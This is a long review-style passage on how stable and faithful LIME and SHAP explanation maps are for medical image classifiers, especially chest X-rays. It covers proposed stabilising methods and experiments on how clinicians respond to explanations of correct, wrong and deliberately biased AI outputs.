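A hospital buying a classifier usually doesn't know where to look for a spurious signal, unlike a tester who has planted a tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested four gradient-based methods, but not LIME or SHAP.

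Some classifiers relied on a tag in hand X-rays. Their maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The maps of classifiers that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was often a false alarm. False alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. For example, if 10 of 100 classifiers used a tag, and maps highlighted it for 9 of those 10 and for 27 of the other 90, only 9 of the 36 classifiers with a highlighted tag would actually use it.

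These rates don't apply to LIME or KernelSHAP. If hiding the tag never changes the output, its true score in either method is zero, and a false alarm has to come from sampling error or the fill. On X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps did not clearly show that a classifier relied on it. LIME and KernelSHAP with a plain fill can't show this either, because hiding parts of an untagged X-ray never makes a tag appear.

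In the study, 200 people also judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. Those who weren't told about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers with any explanation method. Those who were told conclusively rejected them only when using TCAV, which measures how much a classifier relies on concepts that the user names in advance.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts, but in forms that people can't perceive. Both results can be true, because a program comparing maps may detect differences that people miss, as Watson and colleagues' comparison of retrained networks suggested.

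Some 2026 work looks inside the network instead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses training data in which every patient with a pneumothorax also has a chest drain, the tube that treats it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The study uses a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into many separate features, then has an AI system judge from example X-rays whether each feature is a spurious cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* argues for locating the responsible components because LIME and Grad-CAM cannot establish causation. This is only partly right for LIME, because masking a region is an intervention and can show that the region affects the output, at least on masked scans. However, LIME can't show which part of the network is responsible.

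### Randomising the network

Two other tests check whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks had to memorise the training images. If a map looks the same before and after either change, it can't reveal what the original network learned.

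Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps, which keep only the positive signals passed backwards through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any classifier. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, even though the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. Like Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP multiplies gradients by differences in pixel values, so its maps may also keep the outlines of ribs or a heart.

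The 2018 study did not test LIME or the versions of SHAP that use masks. Both depend on the classifier's outputs, so their scores should change if those outputs do. But a random network might give almost the same probability for every masked X-ray, and LIME's standard display would still highlight superpixels with tiny positive coefficients. The test should therefore compare the coefficients rather than the highlighted superpixels.

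If a shoulder stays highlighted at full strength after the network's weights are randomised, the highlight probably reflects the image or the explanation method, not anything the classifier learned. The original map may still have been wrong even if the highlight disappears. For example, a program that used the weights as the seed for random noise would pass the test without explaining anything, because its map would change every time the weights did.

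### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so a map has no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest X-ray datasets* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. They could separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection, by sharpness and by contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. Because this test examines the data, it can show that a shortcut is available but not whether a particular classifier uses it.

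If a classifier relies on overall sharpness, LIME may spread small scores over the whole X-ray. LIME hides each patch with a flat colour, which removes its fine detail, so the patches with the most detail could get the highest scores. A radiologist might see highlighted ribs or lung vessels and never think of sharpness.

The direction of the X-ray beam through the chest can be a similar shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to be unaffected by this direction, and the classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. But testing at another hospital won't always expose such a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise the beam's direction and the patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. A classifier that uses either one may stay accurate there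 if it is associated with the disease in the same way.

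## Attempts to make the maps more stable

Most remedies target one source of variation: the random masks, the way the image is divided into regions, the fill used for hidden regions, or the choice of method. Several make repeated runs agree, but few studies check whether the steadier map is also more faithful to the model. Most tests used tabular data or everyday photographs, although one method, MindfulLIME, was built for chest X-rays.

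### Deciding how many masks to draw

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide how many masks LIME needs. S-LIME picks features one at a time, always taking the one that correlates most strongly with what the linear model can't yet explain. It accepts the leading candidate only if

*c*₁ − *c*₂ > *Z* × √2 × SE

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the correlations of the top two candidates, SE is the standard error of their difference, and *Z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The √2 allows for sampling error in a second run, because the test asks whether that run would pick the same feature. If the gap is too small, the program estimates how many masks would be enough, draws them and starts again.

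The same test could compare LIME's coefficients on a scan. For regions C and D from the earlier example, with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, the test would need about 17,300 masks. At 4.4 seconds per 1,000 masks, that would take 76 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on a tumour described by 30 measurements and on a hospital patient whose sepsis risk a neural network had predicted from 600 values. The table shows the average Jaccard index between runs.

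| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME had 1,000 samples in each run, while S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the sepsis patient. The table therefore mostly shows that more samples help. S-LIME adds a rule for when to stop sampling. The rule needs an upper limit because if two regions matter equally, no number of samples will separate them.

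### Changing which masks LIME draws

Tan and colleagues proposed GLIME to fix the kernel-width problem they had found. Their GLIME-Binomial draws mostly lightly masked images and weights them all equally, whereas LIME draws masks by coin flips and then gives most of them almost no weight. GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. They prove that with enough masks it gives the same result as LIME with Euclidean distance. At a width of 0.5, a mask hides an average of about one of 60 superpixels, and about a third of the masks leave the image unaltered.

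The main result for GLIME-Binomial is at a width of 0.25, where it was stable with 200 to 400 masks and LIME was still unstable with over 2,000. But at that width, each superpixel has only about a one in nine million chance of being hidden under the formula. A run of 400 masks on an image with 60 superpixels would have about a 0.3% chance of hiding anything. If the experiment followed the formula, the runs probably agreed because they all used copies of the unaltered image, and those can't show which regions matter.

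GLIME-Binomial is more convincing at larger widths, where it also needed fewer masks than LIME. It would help little at the standard package's default settings, where removing the weights would save only about 4% of the masks on a scan with 60 superpixels.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. This avoids choosing a fill, but it measures the classifier's response to noise, which may differ from its response to a missing region.

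### Adding prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combine LIME's estimate with a prior, which is a guess at each coefficient made before drawing any masks. The guess can come from Grad-CAM, from explanations of similar images or from software that searches for hidden faults in the classifier. In simplified form, the new coefficient is

*w* × prior + (1 − *w*) × LIME's estimate

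The prior's weight *w* increases with confidence in the prior and decreases with the number of masks. Because the prior is the same in every run, giving it more weight makes the results more consistent.

Suppose Grad-CAM wrongly gives a rib a score of 0.4, while LIME's estimates vary around the correct value of 0 with a standard error of 0.04. With *w* = 0.5, the combined estimates vary around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02. The map varies half as much between runs, but it wrongly highlights the rib in every run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

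Another test measured faithfulness, using road-sign classifiers with a planted trigger, a small pattern that forces a wrong answer. BayLIME's prior came from a program that tries to reconstruct triggers. The mean overlap (IoU) between the explanation and the trigger was 0.385 for LIME and 0.406 for BayLIME on one classifier, and 0.599 and 0.637 on another. The prior alone scored 0.000 and 0.150, so even a poor prior helped slightly in this test. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

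### Tuning the kernel width

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found that a wider kernel makes LIME more stable but usually makes its linear model fit the classifier less well. The user sets a minimum fit, measured by *R*² (the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model explains), and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that achieves it.

They demonstrated this on a model that used 79 clinical features to predict deaths, and set a target *R*² of 0.9. The search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for another. The second person's explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less stable.

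For the pneumonia classifier that outputs 0.8 only if two patches are both visible, LIME's linear model has an *R*² of 0.67 if all masks count equally. Reaching a target of 0.9 would require a kernel that favours masks hiding less than about a fifth of the scan. The coefficients would then describe smaller changes to the image, so OptiLIME also changes what LIME measures. Two patients' maps may use different kernel widths, which makes their coefficients hard to compare.

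### Replacing random samples with real patients

Zafar and Khan (2019) removed the random draws from LIME in a variant called *DLIME*. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the patient and fits a linear model to the data in it. They compared ten runs of each method on one test case from each of three tables of medical data, on breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis. The average Jaccard distance between runs (1 minus the Jaccard index) was 0 for DLIME and between 0.09 and 0.58 for LIME.

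DLIME used only two clusters for each dataset, so its explanation of a prediction for one patient might draw on data from patients who are quite different. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable records.

Zafar and Khan did not test DLIME on images, and it does not transfer to them easily because it would need regions that match across patients. A blood test measures the same thing in every patient, but the tenth superpixel may be a rib on one X-ray and part of the heart on another.

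### MindfulLIME on chest X-rays

*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) replaces LIME's random masks with a fixed search. It treats the superpixels as a network in which neighbouring regions are linked. It first hides each superpixel on its own and runs the classifier, keeping the mask only if the probability of the finding stays above a threshold, such as 0.79 for pneumothorax or 0.19 for lung opacity. Otherwise it removes that superpixel from the search.

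Next, the program extends each surviving mask by also hiding a neighbouring superpixel, and applies the same threshold. A setting called the number of levels limits how many times the program repeats this step. It then fits a linear model to the surviving masks, as LIME does.

To test MindfulLIME, researchers trained an InceptionV3 classifier on CheXpert and explained its predictions for 200 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, ten times each. MindfulLIME had a stability of 100% with all three segmentation algorithms. LIME was unstable with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 masks, although more masks made it more stable. The paper defines stability as the average IoU with radiologists' boxes, but a score of 100% would then require every map to match the boxes exactly, so the score presumably compares the maps from different runs instead.

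Any deterministic method will score 100% on such a test if its settings and input stay the same, and so will LIME if its random seeds are fixed. MindfulLIME's score therefore confirms that it is deterministic, but is not evidence that its maps are faithful.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar also report that MindfulLIME's highlights were closer than LIME's to the radiologists' boxes, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This held for every segmentation algorithm, with either one or four superpixels highlighted. The result is evidence of plausibility, but they did not test whether the highlighted regions mattered more to the classifier.

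MindfulLIME's threshold is meant to remove unrealistic images, on the assumption that the classifier is less confident about them. But the probability should also fall when a mask hides the disease. For example, if a classifier gives a pneumothorax a probability of 0.90, and hiding the air around the lung lowers this to 0.30, MindfulLIME discards that mask and never hides the region again. LIME's usual regression would then give the region a coefficient of zero, because it is visible in all the remaining masks.

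The thresholds are also averages over scans that the classifier labelled correctly, so many correct predictions fall below them even before masking. If a pneumothorax has a probability of 0.70 on the full scan, the method keeps only the masks that raise it above 0.79.

Growing masks from neighbouring regions can miss findings that substitute for each other. If each lung has an opacity and either one is enough for the prediction, hiding only one leaves the prediction unchanged. A search that stops after a few neighbouring superpixels will never hide both, so neither opacity will seem important.

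At its shallowest setting, MindfulLIME used fewer masks than LIME but took longer. The table gives the average time per X-ray, with the number of masks in brackets.

| Segmentation | Average superpixels | LIME | MindfulLIME, two levels | MindfulLIME, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 49 | 11.6 s (1,000) | 14.5 s (173) | 91.7 s (1,183) |
| Quickshift | 66 | 12.0 s (1,000) | 21.7 s (261) | 258 s (3,275) |
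| Felzenszwalb | 158 | 13.8 s (1,000) | 69.4 s (834) | 1,763 s (17,836) |

This may be partly because MindfulLIME needs the classifier's output on one mask before it can choose the next, whereas LIME can process masks in batches.

### Regions that follow anatomy

Choosing regions by hand or from anatomy stops quickshift from merging a nodule with a rib just because they are equally bright. *LIMEcraft* lets the user outline a region or supply predefined ones, then divides the image by clustering. In one example, the user outlines a skin lesion.

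Using anatomical regions could also remove sampling error. If a second program divided a chest X-ray into 12 regions, such as the heart and the upper, middle and lower parts of each lung, there would be only 4,096 possible masks. The classifier could process all of them in about 18 seconds, so LIME and KernelSHAP would each give the same result every time.

Scoring whole anatomical regions loses detail, since a score for the upper left lung doesn't show whether the classifier used a nodule or the tissue around it. Errors in the outlines would also carry over into the map. The regions must include the corners, shoulders and markers, or the map couldn't show whether the classifier relies on them. Outlining only the areas a doctor considers relevant would make the map look more plausible regardless of what the classifier used.

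Another option is to combine LIME maps from several segmentations. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) did this for microscope images, as Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) describe in *MOXIE*. It tuned the segmentation settings with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best, and then pooled the LIME maps from the best settings. Pooling makes the result depend less on any single set of boundaries, but it also blurs the edges of the highlights.

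### More realistic fills

*Inpainting Insights* tested whether generated fills improve explanations as well as making masked images more realistic. It cropped each photograph to the highest-scoring area and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. Explanations made with fills from the LaMa network did better than those from standard LIME. The test used everyday photographs, so the benefit for scans is unknown.

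Generated fills are slow to compute because a second network must fill in the image for each of about 1,000 masks. The researchers chose LaMa for this partly because newer networks that produce more realistic results are much slower. For X-rays, the network would also need training on suitable scans, and it might add a false sign of disease.

Extending each hidden area by 8 pixels on every side kept LaMa from restoring the object, but the same extension covers a larger share of a small scan. For a square nodule 9 pixels wide, the hidden area would be 25 pixels wide and cover nearly eight times the nodule's area. The nodule's score would then include the effect of hiding much of the surrounding lung.

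A better fill can make repeated runs agree less. If it removes findings more completely, the classifier's outputs will vary more between masks, and the linear model's errors may grow. If the typical error doubled, LIME would need four times as many masks to be as stable as before.

### Averaging the maps

Averaging repeated LIME runs effectively reduces sampling error. If the regions and settings stay the same, the average of ten runs is about as precise as one run with ten times as many masks. Chowdhury and Dubey describe an earlier method that pools LIME runs in this way for brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease.

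Averaging the scores of different methods is harder to justify. In the example with two interchangeable opacities and a side marker, averaging the simplified LIME and SHAP scores gives about 0.21 for each opacity and 0.30 for the marker. LIME's scores measure the effect of hiding a region when most of the scan is visible, and SHAP's measure the region's share of the whole output, but their average measures neither of these.

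In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged explanations of three different models trained on the same tabular data. They consider it an advantage that averaging moves features with conflicting signs towards zero. On a scan, however, averaging two maps would hide such a conflict from the radiologist, because a region that scores +0.2 in one map and −0.2 in the other would average zero, like a region that is irrelevant in both.

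Averaging LIME and SHAP maps can also hide an error that the methods share. If both use a black fill that resembles a pneumothorax, both may give healthy tissue a negative score. Averaging leaves that error in place, and the agreement between the methods makes it look more credible.

A developer could instead train the classifier with a penalty for disagreement between LIME and SHAP, which would change the classifier as well as its explanations. The penalty would favour classifiers in which each image region contributes separately to the prediction, because the two methods agree on those. This might reduce accuracy on findings that depend on several regions together. The methods could also agree when the classifier relies on a shortcut rather than on signs of disease.

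### Showing the uncertainty

Software can show the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, plotted how often each feature reached the top five, and found that only three did so consistently.

The same approach would work on a chest X-ray. Suppose patches A and B have large coefficients, two other regions always rank third and fourth, and the fifth is sometimes C and sometimes D.

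| Region | Coefficient (± standard deviation between runs) | Runs in which it is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 ± 0.013 | 100% |
| B | 0.40 ± 0.013 | 100% |
| C | 0.05 ± 0.013 | 71% |
| D | 0.04 ± 0.013 | 29% |

The display could colour A and B solid red, and C and D pale red with stripes to mark them as uncertain. A radiologist would then know not to give much weight to C ranking above D.

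Repeating the runs with different fills and segmentations would show more of the uncertainty, but an error common to all the runs still wouldn't appear in the spread. Interpreting the spread also depends on knowing the settings used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images, recommends reporting LIME's kernel width, segmentation and sampling settings.

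Chowdhury and Dubey instead show several possible explanations of one prediction. Their program, MOXIE, searches for sets of regions that preserve the classifier's confidence when everything else is blacked out. The sets range from small ones that preserve little confidence to larger ones that preserve most of it. If either of two opacities alone is enough for a prediction, this kind of search could find one set with the first opacity and another with the second.

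MOXIE was tested on 50 images of blood cells and 50 of skin lesions. In one example, the classifier was 99% confident that a lesion was a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), but its confidence fell almost to zero when only LIME's top five regions were visible. The drop doesn't prove that LIME chose the wrong regions, because an image that is about 95% black is unlike anything in the training data.

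MOXIE did better than LIME on every image by a measure that rewards small sets of regions that preserve confidence. But MOXIE searches for such sets and can return many of them, while LIME returned one set of five regions. On the blood cell images, MOXIE found a set that beat LIME's on either size or confidence, and was no worse on the other, in only 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the segmentation.

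### Models that explain themselves

Some researchers would avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist cited by Zhou and colleagues, argues that such explanations can misrepresent the model and that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead.

Rafferty and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model on chest X-rays as an alternative to LIME and SHAP. The model explains its output in clinical terms. One network scores the X-ray for concepts such as "mass" and "nodule", and a second stage predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can see which concepts led to the diagnosis without masks, fills or random samples.

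However, the first stage is still an ordinary neural network. It might report a mass because of a hospital's marker, and the concept score would not reveal this. The scores can also carry hidden information, for example if the network learns to raise the "nodule" score slightly for X-rays from a hospital with many cancer patients. Training requires labels for every concept, and the model may miss signs of disease outside its list of concepts. The evidence that its explanations are better is limited to one radiologist's ratings.

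## What unreliable maps mean for diagnosis

A developer can run LIME a hundred times, edit the scan and compare the results, but a doctor usually sees one map of one patient's X-ray and has to decide whether to accept the classifier's output. Critics argue that maps like those from LIME and SHAP are unfit for that decision. Experiments with doctors support much of this argument, although most of the experiments used other kinds of explanation.

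### The argument against

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust in medical AI, make it transparent or reduce its biases in decisions about individual patients. The argument applies to LIME and SHAP.

1. A map shows where the output depends on the scan, but not what the classifier detected there.
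2. Doctors fill this gap with their own reading, and tend to assume that the classifier saw what they would have looked for.
3. Doctors can't tell by looking at a map whether it is faithful, or which of two conflicting maps is right.
4. A map that happens to fit the suggested diagnosis can therefore increase trust in an output that is wrong.

The conclusion is that doctors should not use such maps to decide whether to accept an output for a particular patient.

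Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia, and a map colours the lower left lung red. The red area contains ribs, blood vessels and part of the heart's edge, and the classifier may have responded to any of them. But a doctor who sees an opacity there will probably assume that the classifier detected it.

Instability strengthens only the third premise, since the first two would hold even if LIME gave the same map every time. If one run highlights the lung and another the shoulder, the doctor can't check either map against the classifier and will probably prefer the lung because it makes medical sense. If the software shows only one run, the doctor won't know that the runs disagree.

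*Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a similar case against requiring explanations by law. Many of the medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use black-box models, so requiring explanations would in practice mean adding post-hoc ones. These would give users what the paper calls "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*), a false impression that they understand the black box better.

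### Replies to the argument

Maps can help developers find faults, which is compatible with the argument here because its conclusion covers only decisions about individual patients. In DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 classifiers, GradientSHAP maps drew the researchers' attention to side markers and shoulders. They treated the maps as leads and edited the X-rays to test them, which a doctor with a patient waiting can't do.

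Another reply is that many clinicians find explanations helpful. Of the seven medical imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In a British experiment, ten nuclear medicine radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system, and all three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt it. But greater trust is a benefit only if it is warranted. If maps raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike, these findings support the fourth premise.

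Some philosophers and doctors point out that medicine often relies on outcomes instead of explanations. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they knew that it worked. This is a reason to trust a well-tested classifier without a map, so it doesn't support using maps. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses this position as reliabilism, a rival to explainable AI. He thinks a model's opacity matters to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients, or that doctors and the model make good decisions together.

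The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a classifier's accuracy can change with the scanner and the patients. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, for example, did worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data. A hospital that bases its trust in a classifier on outcomes therefore needs evidence from its own site, and new evidence when the equipment or software changes.

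Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations are needed because clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems. Validation measures how often a classifier is right, while a doctor needs to know whether it is right about a particular patient. A map meets that need only if it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. In Chapagai and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, the share of LIME's or SHAP's attribution that fell on the chest distinguished the two little better than chance.

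### Studies of doctors using LIME and SHAP

*XIMED* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, December 2025) is the most relevant experiment, because it tested LIME and SHAP on chest X-rays with 97 medical experts. It compared their trust, agreement with the classifier's reasoning and diagnoses before and after they saw the explanations.

SHAP significantly affected whether participants changed their diagnosis. Both LIME and SHAP reduced agreement with the regions that weighed against a diagnosis in the classifier's output. When a participant's first diagnosis was correct, the explanations reinforced trust and agreement.

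These results show that LIME and SHAP maps influence experts, but not that the maps help them. Reassuring experts who are already right can't make their diagnoses more accurate. The effect on safety depends on how the maps influence decisions when the doctor or the classifier is wrong.

Experts may have agreed less with negative regions because they find it hard to interpret a patch that counts against a disease. They may also have been right to object, because a poorly chosen fill can create negative scores for healthy tissue, as in the earlier example of a black patch that resembles a pneumothorax.

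Other studies of LIME mostly measured opinions. In *Evaluating explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) made LIME and Grad-CAM maps for a pneumonia classifier for X-rays and a COVID-19 classifier for CT scans. The 26 medical professionals who judged the maps preferred Grad-CAM for coherence and trust. They gave fairly neutral answers when asked whether such tools increased their trust in AI. The study did not measure whether either map led to better diagnoses.

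*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* compared LIME, SHAP and Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) on endoscopy images. Three groups of 20 people each saw explanations from a different method, and CIU supported their decisions best. With groups this small, chance differences between participants could have affected the ranking.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to explanations from LIME, LRP or counterfactuals, which are altered images that would get a different output from the model. Counterfactuals produced the highest understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

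### Convincing maps of wrong outputs

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested the fourth premise most directly in *Fool Me Once?*, using Grad-CAM. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of support: the AI's suggested finding alone, or the finding with a map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

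Three radiologists also rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much clinically correct information it contained. This rating does not measure faithfulness. Splitting the explanations at the median rating gives four situations, which Kayser and colleagues named.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Revealing: the poor explanation can expose the error | Misleading: the good explanation makes the error convincing |
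| AI is right | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a correct finding | Convincing: the good explanation supports a correct finding |

In the misleading and confusing situations combined, participants who saw maps were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. Across all situations, the four kinds of support did not differ significantly. The maps therefore did harm in some cases and may have helped in others, which the average doesn't show. A doctor can't tell which kind of case they are looking at without already knowing whether the AI is right.

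LIME and SHAP could plausibly have the same effect, because the effect depends on what the doctor sees, not on how the software calculated it. The size of the effect may differ, since LIME's hard-edged patches look different from Grad-CAM's soft blobs. If the maps also vary between runs, whether a doctor catches an error could depend on the random seed. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a nodule, and LIME's fifth highlight falls on a harmless shadow in 71% of runs and on the shoulder in 29%. The patient and the output are the same in every run, but the map is misleading when it highlights the shadow and revealing when it highlights the shoulder.

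Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked the AI with written explanations highest and the AI with maps lowest, slightly below the one with no explanation. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with maps. This weakens arguments that judge whether maps are useful by whether clinicians like them.

### Boxes drawn by experts

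Another experiment gave doctors better explanations than most software could produce. Between April and September 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

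Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the experiment did not test LIME, SHAP or any other attribution method. The table shows how often the physicians' final diagnoses were correct.

| Advice | With boxes | With a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust" and suggest that it may explain the boxes' apparent benefits.

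If boxes help mainly by making doctors accept advice sooner, they help when the AI is usually right, and their position may hardly matter. An inaccurate LIME highlight might then help just as much on average, by speeding up acceptance rather than by showing doctors where to look. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no group with misplaced boxes and no group without explanations.

Susanne Gaube and colleagues compared advice with and without an explanation in a 2023 experiment on X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, participants were more accurate overall when the advice came with a visual annotation, but the improvement was statistically significant only for physicians who were not experts in the task. All the advice was correct, so the experiment did not measure the harm that annotating incorrect advice might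 do.

### Accurate maps of biased models

Faithful maps would remove one danger, but doctors would still have to act on what the maps reveal. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read the cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). According to The Hospitalist, the survey took place between April 2022 and January 2023.

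Every participant saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. Participants were randomly assigned to see heatmaps as well or only the predictions. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over. Another always reported probable heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

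Without AI, participants were right about 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave participants less accurate than they were with no AI.

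The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, on which the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs. The researchers had trained the model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Bone density is a sign of age, so the heatmap appears to have accurately shown that the model was using the wrong features to diagnose pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the heatmap gave them a fair chance to notice the problem.

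The account describes the explanations only as heatmaps, so the figures can't be attributed to LIME or SHAP. The failure is still relevant to both, because a perfectly faithful LIME or SHAP map of the same model should highlight the same bones. Even stable and faithful maps would not be enough if doctors overlook them or don't know what an odd highlight means. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

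Kayser and colleagues' participants seem to have made better use of poor maps when the model's output was wrong, perhaps because they had to rate how useful each explanation was. The ratings were partly meant to make them pay attention to the explanations. Warnings may matter too, as they did for one type of explanation in the earlier study of dog-breed classifiers.

### Small gains and falling trust

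A map can also be harmless but add almost nothing. The review of clinically impactful methods describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps. The second gain, about seven more correct answers among 875 readings, was not statistically significant, and seeing the same scans a third time could have produced it without the maps.

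Explanations don't always increase trust either. Ewals and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists a tool that detects lung nodules, and trust fell significantly in the group that received explanations with its output. The drop could be a good sign if the explanations exposed real weaknesses in the tool. Trust scores alone can't show whether they did, just as a rise in trust doesn't show that an explanation is good.

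*Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies in which medical experts assessed AI explanations, found that few of the studies test whether their results are statistically significant, which makes their conclusions too optimistic. The studies also often leave out details such as what participants saw on screen. That omission is serious for LIME, because its standard display doesn't show how close the fifth-ranked region was to the sixth.

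Some recent trials test written explanations instead of maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to a control group or to one of three formats of written advice from a language model. Its results concern how doctors use written explanations and can't be carried over to coloured regions on an image.

### Two conflicting maps

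None of these experiments gave doctors two conflicting maps of the same prediction and measured how their diagnoses changed. Ihongbe and colleagues' participants gave opinions on maps from two methods but did not use them to make diagnoses. In the endoscopy study, each group saw explanations from only one method. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, but those people were not doctors and the data were criminal records.

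The third premise therefore rests on reasoning about what a map can show, not on an experiment with conflicting maps. The reasoning is sound but limited, and how doctors would respond to conflicting maps remains an open question. They might pick the map that supports their own diagnosis, as the second premise predicts. Or they might distrust the output and look at the scan more carefully, in which case showing the conflict would be safer than showing a single map.

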